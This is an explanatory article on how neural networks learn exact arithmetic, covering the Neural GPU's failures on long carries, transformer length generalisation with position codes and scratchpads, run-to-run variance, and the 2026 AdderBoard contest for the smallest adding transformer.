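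A control can show how much a built-in structure contributes. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) tested one on addition modulo 113, using a lookup table that stored the answers to 3,830 pairs and returned nothing for the other 8,939. A filter then averaged the table's outputs over all pairs with the same sum. The table had stored at least one pair for every possible sum, so the filter produced the right answers for the missing pairs too. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from chance to 100% in all five random splits, although the table had learned nothing about addition. The rule was already built into the filter, since grouping pairs by their sums requires knowing how to add.

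## The Neural GPU and the carries that random tests miss

The arithmetic units in the previous section received numbers as quantities, and their designers had built much of the operation into them. The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, instead receives numbers as strings of binary digits, or bits, and has to learn to add or multiply them from questions and answers alone.

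The network works on a row of cells, one for each symbol of the input. The row starts with the first number, a symbol for the operation and the second number. The network updates every cell with the same formula, which has about 30,000 weights and uses only the contents of that cell and its near neighbours, so it can take numbers of any length. It repeats the update once for each symbol in the input, then reads the answer from the cells.

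Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples of each length, and tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. They compared it with two recurrent networks, one with an added memory (a stack) and one of the type then common in translation. In the scores, an answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

| Operation and length | Neural GPU | Network with a stack | Translation-type network |
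|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

Each score comes from the best of 729 training runs. Many of the other Neural GPUs worked on 200-bit numbers, but usually only a few worked on 2,000-bit ones. Still, testing on numbers a hundred times longer than any in training seems severe, and Kaiser and Sutskever found no error on any input they tried.

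### A carry that crosses the whole sum

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained larger versions of the model, taught them decimal arithmetic and looked for inputs on which they failed. Their models got more than 99% of random sums exactly right on numbers much longer than those in training. But the binary models typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places, and most of the decimal models became unreliable when it had to travel more than six.

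The sum 107 + 21 shows what such a carry involves. In binary, it looks like this:

| | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 107 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum (128) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ones column holds two 1s, which make 2, so it leaves 0 and sends a carry to the left. The twos column holds a 1 and a 0. With the carry, they make 2, so this column also leaves 0 and passes the carry on. The same happens in the next five columns, and the carry stops in the 128s column. If the first number is 106 instead, its last binary digit is 0, no carry starts, and the sum is 127, or 01111111. A model that uses only the three columns to the right of each digit can't get the 128s digit right in both sums, because those three columns are the same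 in both.

In binary addition, only a column with one 0 and one 1 passes a carry on. Two 0s absorb it, and two 1s produce a carry whether or not one arrives. In random binary numbers, half the columns hold a 0 and a 1, so a carry travels k more places with probability 2^(−k), as Price and colleagues point out. For 20 places, the probability is about one in a million.

A longer sum gives carries more places to start, but long carries are still rare. In a random 100-bit sum, 80 columns have at least 20 others to their left, and on average a quarter of those 80 hold two 1s. As a result, only about one sum in 52,000 contains a carry that travels 20 places or more. A model that fails on all of those sums and no others has an 83% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random sums. Even with 2,000-bit numbers, it would fail on only about one sum in 2,100.

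Measurements of a different network show that random sums usually involve only short carries. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained an adder with 99 weights on 16-bit sums. Like the Neural GPU, it updates a row of cells with one local rule, but it continues until nothing changes, so the number of steps reflects how far the carries had to travel. It correctly added random million-bit numbers in 22 steps, and correctly added 1 to a number made of a million 1s in 1,000,001 steps.

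### What harder training examples fixed

Price and colleagues tried to fix this by adding long carries to the training data. Their training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel more than 20 places. The resulting models usually got carries of 20 places right, but not carries of 30. They had still learned a formula that worked only within a limited range, but the limit was now the length of the carry instead of the length of the numbers.

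The results for models trained without such examples fit this interpretation, because both the decimal and binary models seem to have failed roughly where random training data stopped supplying examples of longer carries. In decimal, a column passes on an incoming carry only if its digits add up to 9, which happens about one time in ten, so a carry of six places is about as rare as one of 20 places in binary.

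A few training runs did better. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each model began to get more than half of its sums wrong. This length was between 7 and 9 places for 94% of the models. About 5% reached at least 33 places, 1% reached at least 52, and the best reached 112. The researchers roughly extrapolated that it would take 200 million runs to find a model that could carry 1,000 places. A power law through the 5% and 1% figures alone gives about 3.5 million runs, so the estimate is very uncertain, but both numbers are too large to be practical.

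The same weakness appears in much newer models. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) studied small transformers that can fill in the digits of an answer in any order and normally start with those they predict most confidently. All the sums had 32-digit numbers, so only the carries became harder. After standard training, a model got 100% of ordinary sums right and 99.2% of sums in which at least 28 neighbouring columns each added up to 9. A model trained with a method that gives extra weight to digits it already finds easy would have looked almost as good on a random test, since it got 99.9% of ordinary sums right, but it got only 2.6% of the harder sums right.

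Kim and No also identified the wrong rule behind some of the errors. In 751 cases, a model trained by a third method wrote the digit just to the left of such a run before any digit inside it. Each time, it wrote the digit that would be correct if the carry into that column were the same as the carry out of it. That digit was right 441 times and wrong 310 times. When the researchers made the same model write its answers from right to left, it got every long-carry sum right.

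### Long products and padded zeros

Multiplication failed in more ways than addition. Price and colleagues took a model with an error rate below 1% on random pairs of 100-digit decimal numbers and tested it on pairs whose product was 10¹⁰⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰ − 1. Smaller examples are 16 × 625 = 10,000 and 99 × 101 = 9,999. The model failed much more often on these products, and on highly symmetric numbers in general.

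The Neural GPU also failed on some single-digit numbers padded with leading zeros. A model that answered 2 × 2 correctly gave a long string of wrong digits when 99 zeros preceded each 2, although it still got 3 × 3 right in that form. One model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded this way. The chance that a random string of 100 digits begins with 99 zeros is 10⁻⁹⁹, so a random test would almost certainly never include such a pair.

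Models trained with different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging their outputs can remove those errors, but not the errors on long carries, which all the models got wrong. Kaiser and Sutskever had reported that averages of five models almost always generalised perfectly on binary tasks, which suggests that their tests contained few long carries.

An improved Neural GPU design succeeded more often but still made errors. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) trained five models with this design to multiply numbers of up to 20 bits. On 2,000-bit numbers, all five got more than 90% of the output bits right, and two got more than 99%. Even at 99%, a 4,000-bit product can have about 40 wrong bits. By exact match, the best model got 19 of 1,024 products wrong. Most of the models also made a few errors on short products,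 including some from the training set, which a lookup table would have answered correctly.

### Agents trained on every step

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, gave their models more information to learn from. Their agent moves over a grid like a person working on squared paper. At each step it reads the symbol in its square, writes a symbol there, and then stays or moves to a neighbouring square. The agent is differentiable, meaning its outputs change smoothly with its weights, so the usual training methods work.

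The training examples came from programs the researchers wrote to add and multiply on the grid. The agent received every symbol a program read or wrote and every move the program made, but not its internal state. Papazov and colleagues compare the results with those of the original Neural GPU, which learned only the binary tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Longest training numbers | Agent: no errors up to | Neural GPU: random tests | Neural GPU: structured tests |
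|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits | at least 2,000 | at most 20 |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits | at least 2,000 | at most 8 |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits | – | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits | – | – |

The agents' lengths are where the computer ran out of memory, so their true limits may be higher. But the comparison is uneven, because the agents had a complete worked solution for every example, while the Neural GPU had about 200,000 questions and answers and had to find its own procedure. The agents' success is good evidence that a network can learn to carry out a procedure reliably, but not that it can discover one. Wei's adder had similar help, because it trained on single steps of the known rule.

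Papazov and colleagues defend the extra information by citing E. M. Gold's theorem that no method can identify every computable function from questions and answers alone. The theorem doesn't show that addition needs the extra information. Kaiser and Sutskever note that binary addition is simple enough for much older learning methods if the digits of the two numbers are lined up in advance.

For addition, the repeated-digit pairs in the agents' structured test also miss the case that broke the Neural GPU, in which a carry travels through a run of columns that only pass it on. At each length, Papazov and colleagues used ten random pairs and all pairs of numbers that repeat a single digit, which they had found to be the hardest. In 777 + 444, every column produces its own carry, while in 999 + 000 every column would pass a carry on, but none arrives. The training set also contained every three-digit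 pair of repeated-digit numbers.

Adding 1 to a number made only of 9s would test the carries that random tests miss. The agent would probably pass. Its number of steps grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length, which suggests that it moves back and forth between the two numbers for each column and has to store only one carry at a time.

### Checking every case

For small numbers, a tester can try every pair, as with modular addition. The eight-bit adders in *NCPU*, which also apply one local rule repeatedly, scored 100% on random inputs with all ten seeds. The researchers then retrained two models and tested them on all 65,536 pairs. One made seven errors and the other made six. A random test of 1,000 pairs would have missed all seven errors about 90% of the time.

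For longer numbers, a tester may be able to check the rule itself, as with the arithmetic units whose weights can be read directly. Wei's adder sets every cell to one of a fixed set of symbols after each step, so a tester could check the rule for numbers of any length by trying every combination of neighbouring symbols. Papazov and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two agents like theirs always behave alike, but that doesn't rule out a proof for a particular agent.

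### When a structured test is a fair demand

György, Lattimore and colleagues argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) that a low average error is the wrong standard for rules, because people may apply an algorithm to any valid input and it should be correct on all of them. This is a reply to a defender of the Neural GPU who could object that a tester who hunts for rare inputs can break almost anything. Wei goes further, arguing that any accuracy below 100% on such a task shows that the model has not learned the rule at all. "Not at all" is too strong for a model that carries correctly over 112 places, even though a function with one wrong answer is not addition.

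György and colleagues also prove a limit on what any learner can infer from random examples. The rules "larger than" and "at least as large as", applied to two m-bit binary numbers, disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one random pair out of 2^m. With 20-bit numbers, no learner can reliably tell which rule produced its training data without roughly a million random examples. Testing a model on equal numbers would be unfair if it had seen none in training, because nothing else in the data determines the answer.

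Long carries are different because any sum with a carry of two or three places shows what happens when a carry reaches a column with one 0 and one 1, and the rule is the same in every column. The examples don't force a learner to apply that rule to longer carries, but it needs no further information to do so. The Neural GPU also uses the same formula in every cell and takes enough steps for a carry to cross the whole number. Padded numbers were a fair test too, because Kaiser and Sutskever's training format allowed zeros at the start.

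When random data don't settle the question, the trainer can choose the examples. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes training data for comparing four-digit numbers. The pairs are drawn equally from five groups, defined by how many leading digits the two numbers must share. In one group the two numbers are identical, which would be true of only one pair in 9,000 if the numbers were drawn at random.

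Structured tests are also useful in practice because people don't choose numbers at random. Adding 1 to a counter that stands at 9,999,999 sends a carry through six columns of 9s, and many reference numbers begin with zeros. But a score on structured inputs is not an estimate of how often a model fails in use. The 38 failures on padded pairs don't mean the model would get 38% of a user's products wrong. A tester should choose the structured inputs before running the model and report the random and structured scores separately.

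## Transformers tested on longer numbers than they were trained on

The Neural GPU repeats one local formula along a row of cells, so a longer number only requires more cells. Transformers have no such built-in way of moving along a number. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens. In most of the experiments below, each digit is one token, so "653 + 49 =" becomes seven. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. It updates these vectors through layers of attention, in which each token takes in information from earlier ones, and then writes the answer one token at a time.

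Attention alone ignores the order of tokens. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) proved that a one-layer transformer without information about position must start its answer with the same token for any two inputs that contain the same tokens and end in the same one. It would therefore give the same first digit for 12 + 34 and 43 + 21, although the sums are 46 and 64. At best, such a network gets 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums exactly right. Deeper networks can infer some of the order because each token has access only to the tokens before it.

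Designers usually add a position code. An absolute code has a vector for each position. If training adjusts these vectors, the one for position 50 keeps its random starting values unless some training input was at least 50 tokens long. A relative code describes the distance between two tokens instead. This avoids untrained position vectors, but the distances needed for addition grow with the length of the numbers. In 653 + 49, the 3 and the 9 are three tokens apart, and so are the 5 and the 4. In general, the distance between digits of equal place value is one more than the length of the second number. A network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits has never had to match digits 41 tokens apart, as it must when both numbers have 40 digits.

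An experiment without arithmetic shows how much the position code matters. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained small transformers to copy the token three places back, on inputs of up to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, a network with a relative code was still 100% accurate, while the accuracy of one with a learned absolute code fell to 37%. The second network was accurate at the positions it had trained on, which made up a third of the input, and at chance on the rest. But the distance in this task is always three, so the success of the relative code does not carry over to addition.

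### More data and larger models

In *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) took T5, a pretrained language model, and trained it further on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" They found that accuracy depended heavily on how the numbers were written. With 1,000 training examples and ordinary numerals, a version with 220 million weights got no sums right for numbers with five or more digits. T5 splits numerals irregularly, so 132 might become 1 and 32 while 232 becomes 23 and 2. When the researchers labelled each digit with its power of ten, writing 832 as "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", accuracy was close to 100% for numbers of up to 15 digits.

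These labels did not solve the problem of longer numbers. After training on up to 15 digits, models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights all scored zero on 20-digit numbers. After training on up to 30 digits, the 770-million-weight model scored between 20% and 50% on 60-digit numbers, whether it was trained on 100,000, one million or ten million examples. With longer training, its score on long numbers eventually fell, although accuracy within the training range stayed at 100%. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that neither more weights nor more examples would make these models learn a rule that works at every length.

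Model size did make a difference in one of their tests. When they trained on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested on 60 digits, only a fifth longer, the largest version got 98.8% of sums right. But the 770-million-parameter version got only 44.2%, about half the score of the 220-million-parameter version.

The wrong answers often skipped digits. In one answer to a 60-digit sum, the model wrote the labels in order from 10e60 to 10e38, then jumped to 10e27, leaving out ten digits, and continued correctly to the end. Exact match counts this answer as wrong, but the mistake was in tracking position, and it is little evidence of whether the model can add a column.

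### Writing the ones digit first

If a transformer writes a sum in reverse, starting with the ones digit, it doesn't have to look ahead for carries. Each digit of the sum then depends only on two input digits and an incoming carry, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases.

The network can also find the carry by looking back one column. In 653 + 049, the tens digits 5 and 4 add up to 9, so the tens column sends a carry to the hundreds only if it receives one from the ones. The network has already written 0 as the tens digit of the answer, so the column must have received a carry and sent one on. In general, a column has sent a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two digits. With this method, the network only has to look back one column, even when a carry crosses fifty. In a trained one-layer network, Cho and colleagues found attention patterns that fit this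 method. One part of the layer drew on the two digits of the current column, and another drew on the two digits and the answer digit of the column before.

Writing the answer in reverse did not help on its own. In the 60-digit test of Nogueira and colleagues, it lowered the 220-million-parameter model's score from 86.2% to zero. Reversing the answer simplifies the carry, but the network must still find the right column.

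### Codes tied to place value

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, combined reversed digits with several ways to help the model find the right column. They put the same letter before digits in the same column, a method from earlier work that turns 42 + 39 = 81 into a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They also used a relative position code called FIRE, which depends on a ratio of two logarithms. The numerator grows with the distance between two tokens, and the denominator grows with the position of the later token. The ratio stays between 0 and 1, even for inputs longer than those in training. Finally, they drew the positions in each training example at random, in increasing order, from a range longer than any test input. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) also uses random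 positions, but they need not be whole numbers.

The best of ten networks trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. Networks trained on up to 30 digits generalised to 45 digits, those trained on up to 20 generalised to 25, and those trained on up to 10 did not generalise at all. Without the letters, no position code gave good results on longer numbers.

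*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) builds the alignment into the position code. Its "Abacus" code has one vector for the ones digit, one for the tens digit and so on, and uses the same vectors in both numbers and in the answer. Training on 20-digit numbers would normally leave the vector for the 21st place untrained. During training, the count therefore started at a random value between 1 and 100, so a 20-digit number might use vectors 81 to 100. In the test, the count started at 1, and a 100-digit number used only vectors that had already been trained, although the network had never received a number that long.

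Ordinary transformers with this code, trained on 20 million sums of up to 20 digits, got 92.9% of longer sums exactly right when tested on numbers of up to 100 digits. A version that ran the same layers repeatedly, with the input supplied again each time, got 99.1%. McLeish and colleagues report success on numbers of up to 120 digits. The random starts would have trained the vectors up to about the 120th place, and the researchers acknowledge that the code cannot work for places that never occurred in training.

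Cho and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method. Their one-layer networks, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, had a median exact match score above 95% for every length up to 200 digits, the longest their codes allowed. However, they chose which version of each network to test by its loss on 200-digit sums. The test would have been stricter if they had chosen by error on numbers within the training range, as Madsen and Johansen did for arithmetic units.

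Later experiments support the 2021 finding about size better than the one about length. Zhou and colleagues got 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums with a model of 5 million weights, more than they got with one of 268 million. Cho and colleagues found that a six-layer model did slightly worse than a one-layer model. Performance on longer numbers improved because the designers gave the models information about which digits belong together.

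### Scratchpads for longer calculations

Adding many numbers or multiplying two long ones means combining many digits across many columns, which a network can't easily do at once. A scratchpad lets it write intermediate results before the answer. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, so each step adds only two numbers.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, combined scratchpads with two position codes per token, one for the digit's place value and one for which number in the list it belongs to. They trained on sums of two to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. The median exact match score was at least 90% for every size up to thirty numbers of thirty digits. Networks that used the same scratchpad with FIRE position codes, or with none, failed completely on thirteen numbers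 of thirteen digits.

For multiplication, the researchers used a more detailed scratchpad and three codes per token. After training on factors of up to ten digits, the networks had a median score of at least 78.55% when one factor had up to 20 digits and the other up to 15. Like the agents in the previous section, these networks trained on complete worked solutions.

### Same data, same training score, different models

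Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks on the same sums in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten had a training loss close to zero and got every sum within the training range right. Their results on longer numbers differed widely, and McLeish and colleagues describe a range from near-perfect scores at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data. Changing only the order often changed the result a lot, though some starting weights did well with almost any order. Scores on long numbers also rose and fell during training, while scores on numbers of the trained lengths stayed perfect. Common methods for steadying training, such as weight decay, reduced the variation only slightly.

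The published scores therefore depend on how the researchers summarised their runs.

| Study | Longest training numbers | Test numbers | Exact match | Summary of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | best of 10 |
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | up to 100 digits | 99.1% | mean of 3 |
| Cho and colleagues, two numbers | 30 digits | up to 200 digits | over 95% | median of 8 |
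| Cho and colleagues, many numbers | ten numbers of 10 digits | up to thirty numbers of 30 digits | at least 90% | median of 8 |

As with the arithmetic units, the best result from ten runs does not show the success rate. A median above 95% guarantees only that at least four of the eight runs scored above 95%. A mean of 99.1% over three runs is more informative, because no run can have scored below 97.3%. But three successes in three runs are compatible, by Wilson's formula, with any success rate from 44% to 100%.

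Researchers still report best runs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares nine position codes on tasks other than arithmetic and reports, for each design, the longest range that any of its five seeds reached. Reporting the best run suits a study of what transformers can learn in principle.

### A thousand digits in 2026

Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, took a different approach and removed the position code. The transformer has an added component that passes a short list of numbers, its state, from one token to the next. Each possible token x has its own matrix M, and the state h changes by the rule

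hₜ = M(xₜ) hₜ₋₁.

For addition, a state of two numbers would be enough, with (1, 0) meaning no carry and (0, 1) meaning a carry. If a column's digits add up to 9, its matrix should leave the state unchanged. Otherwise, the new state should be (0, 1) if the sum is more than 9 and (1, 0) if it is less, whatever the previous state was. Mohri's network had a state of four numbers and learned the matrices from examples.

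Mohri trained the network on sums of 10 to 40 digits. It scored 100% by exact match at every length tested, up to 1,000 digits, with negligible variation across five seeds. The longest test length was 25 times the longest training length, compared with about seven times for position coupling. But the task description suggests that the network received the two numbers one column at a time. If so, the digits were already lined up, and the network only had to learn the carry.

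An ordinary transformer in the same experiment fell to 0% at 100 digits. It is a weak baseline because it used learned absolute position codes, and most of the codes it needed for longer sums had never been trained. The experiment shows that the new design works, but not that it works better than a transformer with codes tied to place value.

Carrying also needs a harder test. Mohri's method of constraining the matrices cannot produce entries of exactly 0, so a carry may shrink slightly at every column that should pass it on. If it lost 0.1% at each column, only 37% would remain after 1,000 columns. Adding 1 to a number made of a thousand 9s would show whether this loss causes wrong answers.

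*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* makes a similar case for multiplication. Its network, whose runs with different seeds were described earlier, uses a grid in which each cell starts with the product of one bit from each factor. A local rule moves these products diagonally into the first column and passes carries along it. A version with 321 weights, trained on factors of two to six bits, got every tested product right at lengths up to 4,096 bits. However, the test used only 50 pairs at each length above 16 bits, and the training examples were single steps of the correct method.

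Transformers trained on the same grid learned the single steps perfectly, but their scores fell to zero when they had to apply these steps repeatedly to larger grids, with or without position codes. The paper attributes this to attention dividing a fixed total among all the cells, so that a pattern learned on a small grid changes on a larger one. The grid already arranged the digits suitably, which suggests that alignment is not the only obstacle for transformers.

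### Whether a fixed-width adder has failed to add

Researchers disagree about what it means when a transformer fails on numbers slightly longer than those it was trained on. Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, argue that a system must have captured the rule to succeed on numbers with more digits than any in training. Cho and colleagues treat failure on longer inputs as evidence that a model does not genuinely understand the task. This does not follow from Fujisawa and Kanai's claim, because longer sums also test whether a model can represent long numerals, as Barman and colleagues acknowledge.

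An eight-bit adder cannot represent 300, so it gives 44 (300 minus 256) for 200 + 100. This error does not show that the circuit lacks the rule for addition. Similarly, a transformer with no trained code for the 41st place could fail on longer numbers even if it has learned the rule. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, names the position code as the main cause of such failures, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out that learned absolute codes are undefined beyond the training length.

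A transformer can even be a fixed-width adder by construction. Cho and colleagues proved that suitable weights allow a one-layer transformer with their position code to add any two numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where d is the length of its vectors and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With d = 64, the limit is 8,388,606 digits. Such a network adds correctly up to its limit, and its failure beyond that would say nothing against the rule it uses.

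Experiments can settle whether this defence applies to a trained network, for example by changing the position code and keeping the task the same. Cho and colleagues trained networks with ordinary absolute codes but random starting positions, so that training covered every code. These networks still generalised poorly, so untrained codes cannot have been the whole problem. When they gave digits of equal place value the same code, the networks succeeded up to 200 digits. Sums of up to 30 digits had therefore contained enough information to learn how to add a column, and the earlier networks had lacked a way to find the right one.

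This result supports the defence of the position code, but it also limits what we can say the successful networks have learned. Zhou and colleagues divide addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry, and they regard the first as harder. When they tested networks trained on ten-digit numbers on eleven-digit sums, a common mistake was to add digits next to the correct ones. A code tied to place value does most of the work of finding the right digits in advance, so a network that uses one has learned to add columns that were already lined up for it.

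Another test is how well a network scores at lengths for which all its codes have been trained. The networks of Cho and colleagues had trained codes for numbers of up to 200 digits, whatever the length of the training sums. Networks trained on up to 10 digits met the researchers' standard of a 95% median only up to 70 digits, and those trained on up to 20 met it only up to 135. Missing codes cannot explain these failures. Only the networks trained on up to 30 or 40 digits still met the standard at 200 digits, the longest length the codes covered.

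The variation between seeds supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues' ten networks had the same position code and training data, but only some could add 100-digit numbers. The code may have made success harder but did not prevent it, so the networks that failed must have learned something different from those that succeeded.

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers without position codes to sort lists of 16 numbers. All of them reached 100% accuracy in training, but their starting weights determined which of two methods they learned. Networks that used both attention layers could also sort much longer lists. Those that used only the first layer failed on these and on lists of consecutive numbers, even short ones. Lists of consecutive numbers are rare at the training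 length, so ordinary tests had missed the error. The failure on long lists was a sign of a flaw already present within the training range.

A tester can check addition for the same sign by trying unusual sums of familiar length. If a network trained on 40-digit numbers gets some 40-digit sums wrong, missing position codes can't explain the errors. The reverse test is to present a short sum with codes from outside the training range. If a network with absolute codes can add 3 and 4 at familiar positions but not at unfamiliar ones, the codes caused the failure, because the arithmetic is the same.

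Anyone who claims a transformer is a fixed-width adder should be able to state its width in advance and show that it makes no errors within that width. The T5 model that scored between 20% and 50% on 60-digit numbers does not fit that description, because whether an eight-bit adder gets a nine-bit sum right does not depend on a random seed. A network that is exact up to a limit set by its codes does fit, and can accurately be said to add numbers up to that length.

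## The 2026 contest for the smallest transformer that adds

In February 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos started AdderBoard, a public contest to build the transformer with the fewest parameters (weights) that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999. To qualify, a network must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. The contest's checking program also tries ten edge cases, including boundary values and the longest possible carries.

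The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest network they could for this task. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Other entrants have since submitted networks with fewer than 100.

There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of such numbers, so there is no need to keep the test pairs out of the training data. If a network trained on a billion random pairs, the chance that any of them appeared among the 10,000 test sums would be about one in ten million. The network therefore can't pass by looking up memorized sums. But it runs inside an ordinary computer program, which could do the adding instead.

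### Keeping the addition inside the network

Most of the rules are meant to prevent this. The network must contain at least one attention layer and write its answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input for the next. Carries must pass between columns through this process, not through a variable in the surrounding program. The network's own code may not loop over digits or manipulate text. For doubtful cases, Papailiopoulos suggests checking whether the same code could run a different task with different weights. Entrants may choose how to write the numbers, for example with the ones digit first, as long as the format is fixed and doesn't give away the answer.

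The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest with tighter control. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, the organisers' program generates the digits. The entrant supplies only the network, two functions that turn numbers into tokens and back, and two limits on the tokens. This removes the most obvious place to hide addition code, though someone still has to check the two functions.

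### Weights set by hand and weights found by training

AdderBoard ranks networks with hand-set weights separately from trained ones. A hand-set network that adds shows that its design can represent addition, but training might never produce those weights. Entries in the trained category must use a training method that would also work on other tasks, and one that succeeds shows that its design can also learn addition.

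In April 2026 the contest's page listed the record networks as having 10 parameters with hand-set weights and 62 with trained weights, both scoring 100% on the test. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already reported a trained network with 57 parameters in March. The hand-set record fell further in October, when *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) described a five-parameter network that an AI research agent had designed in eight minutes from the rules alone. The paper gives the previous best as ten parameters on a strict count, or six on a disputed one.

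The five-parameter network writes the ones digit first. It places the ten digits around a circle, as the modular adders did with their numbers, so adding ten leads back to the same digit. One part of its attention layer reads the two digits in the current column, and the other reads the column before it to find the carry, as in the method from the previous section. Subtracting that earlier column's answer digit from the sum of its two digits gives 9 or 10 if the column sent a carry and 0 or −1 if it did not, so the network adds one when the result is above a threshold between these values. Accuracy fell to zero when random weights replaced the five chosen ones, so the surrounding code could not add without them.

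*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a contestant's account of a 36-parameter network, describes a way to add without carrying. The network writes the leading digit first. Its attention gives each digit a tenth of the weight of the digit to its left, so it can add both numbers into a single large quantity. It then subtracts the digits it has already written and picks the largest digit that fits into what remains. Holding the whole sum in one value takes eleven significant digits. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning give only about seven, so the network uses 64-bit numbers. The contestant doubts that training could find such a solution, partly because its very large outputs would probably make training unstable.

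Failed attempts at training are weaker evidence than they seem that a network is too small to learn addition. Several entrants had observed a sharp drop in accuracy at around 800 parameters. The April page still mentions this drop, but it also lists 15 trained networks with fewer than 500 parameters. The early failures reflected the designs and training methods people had tried, not a limit on what a network of that size can learn.

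The records also depend on what counts as a parameter. The 36-parameter network contains 95 non-zero numbers, and its designer gets 36 by not counting identity matrices, which pass values on unchanged. In a later session, Ganesan's agents reduced the five-parameter network to a claimed one parameter by writing the other four values into the code as constants. The agents had pointed out that a reviewer might object, and Ganesan's stricter count put the total back at five.

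AdderBoard doesn't count fixed position codes either. In an earlier, 74-parameter version of MicroAdder, four trained numbers described the digits' positions, and two of them settled at 3.56 and 0.17. Zarechnev then fixed these two at 3.5 and 0.15 and set the others to zero, so the 57-parameter version didn't have to learn them. The rules allow this, and all 57 remaining parameters started from random values, but the design now included some of what earlier networks had learned from examples. The gap between 57 trained parameters and five hand-set ones is therefore only a rough measure of how much harder addition is to learn than to represent.

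### How often random sums contain a long carry

The section on the Neural GPU showed that random binary sums rarely contain long carries. In decimal they are rarer still. In 2,995 + 7, the ones column produces a carry, which passes through two columns that each add up to 9 and stops in the thousands column. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 45 add up to 10 or more and so always produce a carry, and ten add up to exactly 9 and pass one on. A carry that travels through at least k columns of 9 can start in any of 10 − k places in a ten-digit sum, so its probability is about

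(10 − k) × 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ.

This estimate slightly overstates the probability when k is small, because it counts a sum with two such carries twice. The table applies it to models that get every sum with such a carry wrong and all other sums right.

| The model fails when a carry passes through | Share of random sums | Expected errors in 10,000 | Chance of no errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more columns | 3.6% | 360 | almost 0 |
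| 3 or more columns | 0.32% | 32 | almost 0 |
| 4 or more columns | 0.027% | 2.7 | 7% |
| 5 or more columns | 0.002% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 6 or more columns | 0.0002% | 0.02 | 98% |

A model that fails whenever a carry passes through three or more columns would score about 99.7% and qualify. One that fails only when a carry passes through five or more would probably get a perfect score on the random sums. The 99% threshold therefore admits models that have not learned to carry in general, and the random sums barely test the longest carries.

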